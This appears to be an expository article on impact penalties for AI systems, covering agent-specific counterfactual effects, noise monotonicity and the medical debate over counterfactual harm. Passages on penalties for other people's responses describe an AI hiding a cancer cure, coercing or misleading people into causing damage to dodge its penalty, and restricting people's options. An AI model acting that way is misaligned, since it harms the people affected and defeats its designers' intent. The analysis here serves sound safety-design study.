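Here *A*ᵢ,ₜ is the action of agent *i* at step *t*. The model assumes that all the noise variables are independent, so a lasting mood can't affect Ann on both Monday and Tuesday unless the state includes it. If Monday's decision helps to predict Tuesday's even when the recorded state is the same, that is evidence against this assumption, and the model has left something out.

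The main example is an AI that recommends treatments to a clinician, who can override it. The AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts, and the patient does badly. Suppose the patient would have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E. This could be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden E with another treatment that worked.

To separate these explanations, Triantafyllou and colleagues first work out how the clinician would have responded to a recommendation of E. They then construct a mixed world in which the AI does what it actually did, but the clinician acts as they would have after E. The difference between the outcome in this mixed world and the actual outcome is the *agent-specific effect*, here the part of the effect that passes through the clinician.

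In Ann's case, the AI's alternative to working is staying idle. In the mixed world, the AI works, but Ann does what she would have done if it had been idle. If she ignores the AI, she comes in anyway and the effect is zero. If she came in for company, she stays out and the vase survives, so the whole effect passes through her.

Experiments don't determine this effect for a particular occasion, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the average effect through chosen agents isn't identified when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. In the mixed world, the patient is in the condition that followed C, while the clinician responds to the condition that would have followed E, so the calculation needs the joint distribution of the two conditions. A designer who wants to avoid penalizing an AI for what other people do may therefore need a coupling even for an average-first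 penalty.

### Noise monotonicity

Triantafyllou and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming *noise monotonicity*, which applies the monotone coupling to every state and every decision. The designer orders the possible values of each variable. In any given circumstances, a higher noise value must never produce a value earlier in that order. For Ann, the whims that make her more inclined to enter an empty room must also make her more inclined to enter when the AI is there.

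Their theorem is that agent-specific effects on a given occasion are identified if every variable is noise-monotonic in a known order and the noise variables are independent. The proof uses a formula for the probability that a variable *X* would take the value *x* in circumstances *a* and the value *y* in circumstances *b*:

max(0, min[P(*X* ≤ *x* | *a*), P(*X* ≤ *y* | *b*)] − max[P(*X* < *x* | *a*), P(*X* < *y* | *b*)])

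If each outcome is drawn as an interval on the line from 0 to 1, the formula gives the length of the overlap between two intervals. Suppose seeing the AI raises Ann's rate of visits from 10% to 30%, and "stays out" comes before "comes in" on the line. The probability that she would come in either way is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, so a third of her visits with the AI at work would have happened anyway. If her rate is 10% in both cases, she comes in on the same days with or without the AI.

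No record of behaviour could refute this assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a noise-monotone model exists for every multi-agent Markov decision process, with any fixed set of policies and any choice of orders. They build the model by using a separate random number to pick each action and each next state, as the monotone coupling does. This reproduces all the probabilities exactly. If Ann comes for quiet on some days and for company on others, a noise-monotone model still fits her visits perfectly but wrongly implies that she would have come anyway.

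The choice of order can matter a great deal. In one test where the researchers knew the true model, six agents moved up, down or straight through a small network. Errors of up to 0.05 in the agents' estimated chances of moving at random did little harm, but putting the three moves in the wrong order could make the estimated effects much less accurate. Reversing the correct order caused relatively little error, which makes sense because reading the line backwards pairs the same outcomes.

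### Clinicians who trust the AI

Triantafyllou and colleagues then used the same sepsis simulator as Oberst and Sontag. An AI recommends one of eight treatments at each step, and a trust setting determines how often the clinician accepts the recommendation. The researchers collected 100 failed treatments at each level of trust. They found 9,197 alternative actions, by either the AI or the clinician, that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points.

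As trust rose, less of the AI's effect passed through the clinician, and the average effect through the clinician fell to zero when the clinician accepted everything. At a trust level of 0.6, the effect through the clinician was still above 0.75 for nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions. Many of the recommendations that would have saved a patient would therefore have worked largely by changing what the clinician did. An older measure, which follows paths through the causal diagram, gave a positive effect through the clinician even when the clinician never overrode the AI.

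The simulator supplied probabilities but no true counterfactuals, so the researchers had to choose the orders. Five other randomly chosen sets of orders produced similar trends. But they all assume noise monotonicity, so the test doesn't cover clinicians who are more cautious than usual with one recommendation on the same days that they are less cautious with another. The average trend can also stay similar while the answer for an individual patient changes.

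### Dividing an effect among several agents

Later work divides the whole effect of an action between the agents and the environment. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that

total effect = effect through all later actions − reverse effect through the state

We measure the reverse effect from the world where someone acted differently and everyone responded to that. It is the change in the outcome when we put the original action back but leave the responses as they are.

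Suppose the AI moves the vase from a locked cupboard to the shelf. Ann sees the AI, comes in for company and breaks the vase. If the AI had been idle, Ann would have stayed out and the vase in the cupboard. Either change alone would have saved the vase. Keeping Ann out saves it, so the effect through her is 1. With Ann out, moving the vase back to the shelf does no harm, so the reverse effect is 0. The total effect is 1 − 0 = 1, all of it through Ann.

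The designer could instead start from what happened, keep Ann's visit and remove only the AI's action. The vase is then in the cupboard and survives, so the AI's handling of it accounts for the whole effect. If the designer doesn't penalize the AI for effects that come through other people's responses, its penalty is 0 by the first calculation and 1 by the second, even though everyone's whims are known.

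Triantafyllou and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, to divide the effect through later actions among several agents. Each agent's share is the change in the total when that agent is added, averaged over every order of adding the agents one at a time. Suppose Ann and Ben both come in to look at the AI, collide and break the vase. Keeping either of them out would have saved it, so the separate effect through each is 1, although the total is also 1. The Shapley value gives each of them one half.

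This kind of mismatch was common in the sepsis simulator. The researchers selected 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. The separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from the combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always add up to the combined effect.

In one of these failures, the clinician accepted the AI's choice of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead used vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The patient's condition accounts for 54.4% of that effect, and the later actions of the clinician and the AI account for the other 45.6%. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should get only 73.5% of the blame. These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on noise monotonicity and on the order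 of calculation in the formula.

In another experiment, a language model told two simulated robots which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. Making one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one had the same total effect whether the researchers changed the robot's action or the language model's instruction. When they changed the instruction, the whole effect passed through later actions, because an instruction can't move an object.

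### When people notice that the AI is missing

People also respond to an AI's absence. If the start signal failed, they would probably switch the AI on again, as Armstrong and Levinstein grant. They might also scrap the design and build a different AI. The baseline for the first AI would then depend on what the second would do. If the second had a similar penalty, the baseline would also depend on what people would have done without the second AI. Carrying on as usual is one of the less likely responses when an expensive machine fails to start, though it is probably what a designer pictures when imagining inaction.

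Other agents may also react to news of the AI itself. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that if the AI does anything at all, reports of it could affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict some of these effects, every useful action has a high impact, and no penalty weight will make the AI both useful and safe.

One of their remedies is to put a substitute, such as a person or a chatbot, in the AI's sealed box to send out a message if the AI stays off. A message from the box is then no longer a sign that the AI is running. But the AI can now minimize its penalty by imitating the substitute perfectly. To get better advice than the substitute would give, they propose comparing only worlds in which people later announce that the advice was good.

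Armstrong and Levinstein also consider two AIs that each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each AI is designed to care only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both AIs therefore give the right coordinate, and together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each has to act as if the robot in front of it weren't running. They expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

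### Penalties for what other people do

A designer has to decide whether to penalize an AI for what people do in response to it. An AI penalized this way may become *clingy*, interfering with people as well as limiting its own effects. An AI meant to find a cure for cancer with few side effects might find one and keep it secret, because every patient who recovered would be a difference from the world where the AI did nothing.

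The designer could try to exempt people's responses by imagining that the AI did nothing while everyone behaved as though it had acted. This fails when the AI's action makes the response possible. Suppose the AI slides the vase to within Ann's reach and she decides to smash it. In the imagined world, Ann still tries to smash the vase, but she can't reach it. The vase survives there, so the AI gets a penalty for her decision.

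For each step in the AI's plan, a more careful method compares what would happen if the AI stopped just before the step with what would happen if it stopped just after, assuming other people take no further action in either case. It penalizes only differences that also appear in the actual outcome, so an AI that knocks a vase off a table and catches it gets no penalty. The method also doesn't penalize the AI for Ann's decision to smash the vase.

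This exemption lets the AI avoid penalties by getting other people to do the damage, through threats, bribes or misleading information. The AI might force Ann at gunpoint to break the vase, or it might do something harmless after which she decides to break it. Agent-specific effects don't separate these cases, because the whole effect passes through Ann in both. The designer could add a rule against manipulation, but it is hard to define manipulation without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the AI could still use any kind the definition leaves out without penalty. The exemption would cover almost all the impact of a language model that only sends messages, since that impact passes through whoever reads them.

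Penalizing an AI for people's responses still gives it a reason to keep the cure secret, because silence keeps the world close to the inaction baseline. But the penalty plausibly wouldn't make the AI paralyse people who would have been busy anyway, since paralysing them is itself a large change from that baseline. It might even teach the AI to avoid undue influence.

The stepwise baseline avoids part of the problem. Once the AI has acted, people's responses belong to the new baseline, so the AI gains nothing by suppressing them. If the penalty looks ahead to later consequences, the AI will also prefer actions that provoke smaller responses, as a considerate person might. But it could also restrict people's options before it acts, so that they can't respond. That restriction would be penalized too, though perhaps less than the responses it prevents.

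### Should a choice be fixed, redrawn or averaged?

To set the baseline, the designer can keep Ann's actual choice, keep her whim and work out how she would have responded to an idle AI, redraw her choice at random, or compare only how often she comes in. The table gives the average penalty for each method when any difference in the vase has a penalty of 1. In the last row, the AI can predict Ann's whims. It puts her off on the 10% of days when she would have come and invites her in on another 10%. The column for keeping her whim assumes that the designer knows it too.

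| What the AI does | Keep her choice | Keep her whim | Redraw her choice | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Invites her in every day | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps her away with a sign | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Changes which days she comes | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |

Keeping Ann's actual choice in the baseline makes the AI indifferent to influencing her. It can invite her in every day, knowing she will break the vase, and the vase breaks in the baseline too. This method respects her decision only if the AI had no part in it.

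Redrawing Ann's choice gives the AI a reason to make people predictable. It gains by keeping her away, just as it gained by locking the door when the designer simulated inaction with fresh random draws. If she came in on most days, the AI would gain by making sure she came in every day.

If the designer averages first, the AI can choose Ann's days for her without penalty, just as it could choose the winner of an election with a fair coin.

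Keeping Ann's whim fixed is closest to what people mean by what she would have done, and it is the only method in the table that penalizes the AI for changing which days she comes in without also penalizing it for doing nothing. But the designer has to know how to separate her whim from her way of responding. A designer who knew only that she comes in on 10% of days either way, and assumed noise monotonicity, would get 0 in the last row instead of 0.20. Even with the right split, this method can make the AI clingy. If seeing the AI draws Ann in on days when she would have stayed out, the AI has a reason to lock the door on those days.

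Some people randomize in a way that leaves a record. To be unpredictable, a guard might toss a coin each evening to decide which of two doors to check. If the coin lands before the guard learns anything about the AI, and the AI can't affect the toss, the designer can use the same result to work out which door the guard would have checked without the AI. The answer still depends on whether heads would have meant the same door.

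## Should an AI's decisions depend on counterfactuals that cannot be identified?

Even a designer who could discover Ann's whims would have to decide whether the AI should act on them. Statisticians and computer scientists disagree about a similar question in medicine, where a treatment may save some patients and kill others who would have lived without it. Doctors usually can't tell these patients apart, and trials don't determine how many there are of each.

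### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but doctors would choose treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

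To measure this difference, Richens and colleagues compare each action with a default action, such as no treatment, a placebo or the usual care. Let *U* be the value of an outcome to the patient. If action *a* leads to outcome *y*, its harm is

*h* = Σ P(default outcome is *y*\* | *a*, *y*) · max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

where the sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have had. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. An action's advantage over the default, in expected utility, is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the treatments compare as follows:

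| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: survives, would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Harm: dies, would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Gain in the recovery rate | 30% | 30% |

An AI that maximises recovery is indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues propose that it should maximise *U* − *λh* instead, where *h* is harm and *λ* is the AI's aversion to it. With any positive *λ*, the AI prefers treatment 1. The *λh* term has the same form as an impact penalty with the default action as the baseline, and it compares outcomes before averaging.

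The recovery rates don't determine the harm figures. If 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment, the treatment could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20% of all patients who receive it, counting only deaths of people who would have lived untreated. The figures of 0 and 10% come from the description of how the treatments work, plus an assumption that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who wouldn't.

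Sometimes the counterfactual is easy to work out. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An AI that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An AI that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade. If its aversion to variance is strong enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse AI never reduces Alice's expected return. It can calculate what she would have earned without its action because its choice doesn't affect the market.

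### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility for the user and less expected harm. Their main theorem is that, for any factual objective, the relation between actions and outcomes could change so that a policy optimal for that objective takes strictly harmful actions, even if the AI is retrained after the change. The harm-penalised objective never has this problem.

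The theorem requires a default action and at least two others. The user must also care enough about outcomes that each action's worst result is worse than any other action's best. This excludes, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated. The proof covers single decisions in which the action and the outcome have no hidden common causes.

The theorem doesn't give the probability of such a change, and it assumes that the harm-averse AI knows the correct causal model afterward. Suppose a manufacturer alters treatment 1 so that it works like treatment 2, with the same recovery rate. An AI with a factual objective would keep using treatment 1, and so would a harm-averse AI, unless it could detect the change from something other than the recovery rate. Richens and colleagues suggest using upper bounds on harm when the causal model is unknown, but the upper bound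 is 20% for both treatments.

They also applied their measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. The model assumes that a patient's random terms are the same at every dose, which trials can't confirm if each patient receives only one dose.

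### Harm as something an action causes

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a *default utility*, a baseline level of well-being. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. Their test for causation allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes.

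This matters when something else would have done the same damage. Suppose a military drone must choose whether to bomb a camp of refugees or a camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so by a simple comparison with inaction, the drone did no harm. But the rebels didn't kill them. If we hold that fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees survive, so the drone harmed them. By the same reasoning, treatment 2 could count as harming the full 20% of patients it kills, including the half of them who would have died of the disease.

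Richens and colleagues object that this definition is too hard to compute except in small models, and that it can classify harmless actions as harmful. Both accounts still require knowing the causal model.

### The case for using outcome statistics

Dawid and Senn call counterfactual treatment rules "dangerously misguided". They recommend ordinary statistical decision theory, in which a doctor estimates the probabilities of each outcome under each treatment, for patients like this one, and chooses the treatment with the best expected result. Apart from their doubts that the pairs of potential outcomes exist, they object to the choices that counterfactual rules recommend. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The treatment saves 49% of patients and kills 21%. If a rule counts each patient killed as three times as important as each patient saved,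 the treatment's score is

0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.14

The rule therefore withholds the treatment. Out of 1,000 patients, 790 die instead of 510.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that such rules generally lead to extra deaths. Choosing a treatment by a counterfactual rule is equivalent to minimising deaths subject to limits on how many patients the choice may harm or fail to save. These limits can't lower the minimum number of deaths, and they generally raise it. Sarvet and Stensrud instead define *interventionist harm* as giving a patient a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given what is known about that patient. Experiments can measure this harm, and by this standard the harm in the example comes from withholding the treatment.

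The extra deaths don't refute the counterfactual rule, because any aim other than survival, such as reducing pain or cost, can also lead to more deaths. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may knowingly accept the extra deaths. But Sarvet and Stensrud point out that nobody can directly observe what those deaths were supposed to achieve, since a hospital that can count the patients who died still can't identify the untreated survivors whom the treatment would have killed. They argue that a government that bases policy on such groups forces everyone to conform to an unverifiable metaphysics.

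Medical practice doesn't clearly support the counterfactual definition either. When trials find two treatments equally good, a doctor can prescribe either and still meet the accepted standard of care, even though some patients who die on one might have lived on the other.

### Mueller and Pearl's reply

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that experiments provide information about a group of people who resemble the patient, while a doctor has to decide about one individual. In a reply to Sarvet and Stensrud printed in 2025, they call the counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies" and give an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seems to detect a harmful treatment.

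In this example, the treatment lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points in a trial. The trial data alone are compatible with the treatment killing nobody who would have lived without it. But when Mueller and Pearl add records of men who chose for themselves whether to take it, Tian and Pearl's bounds on the share of men the treatment kills narrow to a single value, 21%.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in their *Rejoinder*, which they posted before the commentary appeared in print, show that the same data reveal the harm without any pairing of outcomes. They divide the men by which treatment they would choose. The trial doesn't record this, but the choice records give the outcomes of men who got what they wanted, and subtraction gives the rest. Their figures imply the following survival rates:

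| Men | Share of all men | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 49% | 21% |

The treatment is bad for men who would decline it. If doctors give each man what he would choose, 70% survive, which is better than treating everyone or no one. The benefit and harm are 49% and 21%, as in Dawid and Senn's example, so dividing patients by what they would choose would avoid having to weigh patients killed against patients saved.

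Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the counterfactual and interventionist analyses always detect harm in the same cases, provided the trial and the records describe the same population. If the treatment raises the average death rate among patients who would choose it or among those who would decline it, the data imply that it kills some patients who would have lived without it. Otherwise, the data don't imply this. Mueller and Pearl had compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which are indispensable even for studying real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that mathematicians have often found ways to do without imaginary numbers.

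Their theorem is about detecting harm, so it doesn't settle how much harm there is or how much that harm should count. It also doesn't help with the two treatments Richens and colleagues describe. Both raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%, so trials reveal no harm under either analysis.

Other evidence, such as an autopsy, could show whether a patient died of the disease or the drug. Once doctors record the cause of death, it becomes an ordinary outcome, and an interventionist can count death from the drug as worse than death from the disease. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and this approach would count all of them, while the counterfactual measure counts only 10% of patients.

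### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that decision rules of this kind need stochastic potential outcomes. In their choice between a six-chamber and a seven-chamber revolver, the six-chamber gun is the default, and the rule gives being killed by the switch twice the weight of being saved by it. If the spins are independent, switching to the seven-chamber gun saves the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills them with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The value of switching is

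½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

The rule therefore recommends the gun that is more likely to kill the player. Gelman and Mikhaeil fix this by giving each gun a survival probability and applying the unequal weights to the difference between the probabilities. The value of switching is then ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player should switch. For an impact penalty, this corresponds to averaging over outcomes before comparing actions.

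Gelman and Mikhaeil don't think this is always right. Suppose one antidote for a snakebite fails in the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but whether each antidote would save a patient is now a fixed fact about that patient. Here they let the unequal weights apply to individuals, so the rule can favour the antidote with which more people die. Someone who thinks an AI should apply this distinction has to decide whether a vase's breaking is more like the result of spinning a cylinder or the effect of a genetic condition, which can't be determined from breakage rates.

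### Which axiom each side rejects

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, August 2026) defends the rule that Gelman and Mikhaeil criticise. It applies the numbers from the roulette example to a judge's choice between releasing someone before trial and requiring cash bail. Bail slightly lowers the average rate of rearrest, but it also causes some people to be rearrested who otherwise wouldn't have been. A judge might reasonably give more weight to harm done by the state, so a preference that seems absurd in roulette can make sense in court.

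Their main result builds on the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944 to characterise people who maximise expected utility:

- *Completeness*: the person can rank any two prospects.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: a preference between two prospects survives mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportion.
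- *Continuity*: small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference.

Koch and colleagues apply these axioms to prospects that specify the action taken and the outcome of every possible action, including those not taken. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if that person maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility. A person can therefore coherently care about what would have happened.

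Two further axioms separate the sides in the dispute. Under *irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes*, only the probabilities of the actual outcome matter for a given action and given facts about the patient. Adding this axiom to the first four leaves only ordinary utilities. Under the weaker *irrelevance of counterfactual correlation*, the outcomes of other actions can also matter, but only through the separate probabilities for each action, so the coupling makes no difference. Adding this axiom instead leaves the additive utilities, which Koch and Imai had already shown are exactly the ones experiments can always identify.

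Suppose a drug works like treatment 1 in one population and like treatment 2 in another. The separate recovery rates are the same in both, so the correlation axiom requires indifference about which population receives the drug. Richens and colleagues must reject this axiom, and therefore the stronger one too. Dawid and Senn would accept both axioms but reject the step before them, in which people are asked to rank prospects made of outcomes that can never occur together.

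Koch and colleagues argue that Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy violates independence. Suppose everyone takes a new treatment. In one population it saves everyone, and in another it kills everyone who would have lived on the old treatment. The first is clearly better, so by independence a mixture with 40% from the first and 60% from the second should be better than the second alone. But one version of the remedy gives a fixed reward if the new treatment has the higher survival rate and zero otherwise. The mixture and the second population then both score zero, because the old treatment has the higher survival rate in each.

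Gelman and Mikhaeil's own calculation multiplies the weight by the size of the difference. For a single group of patients, this ranks treatments in order of survival rate, so independence holds but the extra weight on harm has no effect. If the results for several groups are added up, the extra weight matters again and independence can fail.

Another objection is that counterfactual rules can rank options in a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with three treatments scored by the patient's later health. Treatment A gives a score of 4 with probability 5/6 and otherwise 1. Treatment B gives 2 or 5 with equal probability. Treatment C gives 3 with probability 5/6 and otherwise 6. If the outcomes are independent, a patient does better on B than on A 58% of the time, better on C than on B 58% of the time, and better on A than on C 69% of the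 time. A hospital that always switched to the treatment that made more patients better off than worse off would switch from A to B to C and back to A indefinitely.

Koch and colleagues reply that each comparison involves a different pair of joint outcomes, so the cycle doesn't violate transitivity on their larger set of prospects. But the hospital would still be switching treatments. An impact measure with a fixed inaction baseline avoids the cycle because it gives each option one number. A measure that used the current treatment as its default could reintroduce the cycle.

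### Should an AI pay for changing who is harmed?

When two policies break the same number of vases but different people's vases, the designer can often penalise the change without a coupling. For example, suppose Ann's vase breaks on 10% of days under inaction and Ben's never does, while under the AI's policy Ben's breaks on 10% of days and Ann's never does. Each owner's risk has changed by 0.10, so an average-first penalty that treats each vase separately is 0.20. The AI should incur this penalty because Ben has a good reason to object before anything breaks.

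The AI should also incur a penalty if it can tell on which days it will save a vase and on which days it will break one. The probabilities then differ once we account for what the AI knows, as they did for men who would choose or decline the treatment.

The hard case is a policy that changes which vases break but leaves every owner's risk at 10%, given everything anyone can know in advance. Before the event, no owner has a reason to prefer inaction unless they think it is worse for an AI to break their vase than for a visitor to break it. If broken vases are all that matters, the penalty doesn't seem to protect anyone.

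The penalty could also do damage. Suppose a policy would halve the breakage rate from 10% to 5%. If it breaks a vase that would have survived with probability *h*, it must save one with probability *h* + 0.05. An AI that gives harm three times the weight of benefit scores the policy as

(*h* + 0.05) − 3*h* = 0.05 − 2*h*

and follows it only if *h* is below 0.025. Experiments allow any value of *h* from 0 to 0.05. It is 0 if the AI never breaks a vase that would have survived, and 0.045 if the outcomes are independent. An AI that assumed independence would stay idle and let twice as many vases break, and no breakage record could show that this was a mistake.

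People sometimes care how an outcome comes about, even when the odds stay the same. Most patients would mind dying from a drug more than dying from a disease, and voters would object to an AI that chose the winner of an election by tossing a fair coin. The designer can often record what people object to, such as the AI's elbow touching the vase or its control of the vote count, and penalise that directly. But this also penalises the AI for breaking vases that would have broken anyway, and it requires the designer to anticipate the objection, which impact measures were meant to make unnecessary.

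### Responsibility after the event

The arguments about choosing in advance apply to an impact penalty, even though the designer usually calculates it after a run, much as people assign blame after the fact. Training responds to the average penalty over many runs, and the penalty is meant to influence what the AI does next, not to decide who is responsible for a particular accident.

If Ann's vase breaks and she asks whether the AI owes her a new one, she wants to know whether her vase would have survived otherwise. Under the equal-risk policy, telling her that the risk was 10% either way doesn't answer this, because the breakage rates don't narrow down the chance that it would have survived. Under the higher-risk policy, that chance is at least two thirds.

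Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that even the law needs counterfactuals. American malpractice cases ask whether a patient would have been injured "but for" the doctor's actions. On one reading, a doctor is liable only if, given what was known at the time, injury was certain with the treatment and impossible without it. Showing this requires only the two outcome probabilities, which must be 1 and 0. But this standard would excuse the AI for every vase it broke under the higher-risk policy. A court that asks whether the AI more likely than not made the difference needs the joint probability, or at least a bound on it.

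Investigators also have evidence that the AI lacked when it acted, such as camera footage of a stumble that nobody could have predicted. They can sometimes use it to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion.

They still have to choose what to compare the accident with. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated system that is more accurate overall than doctors at reading brain scans but misses one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies, and the family compares this with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that were possible under it. Both sides can agree on every counterfactual and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient.
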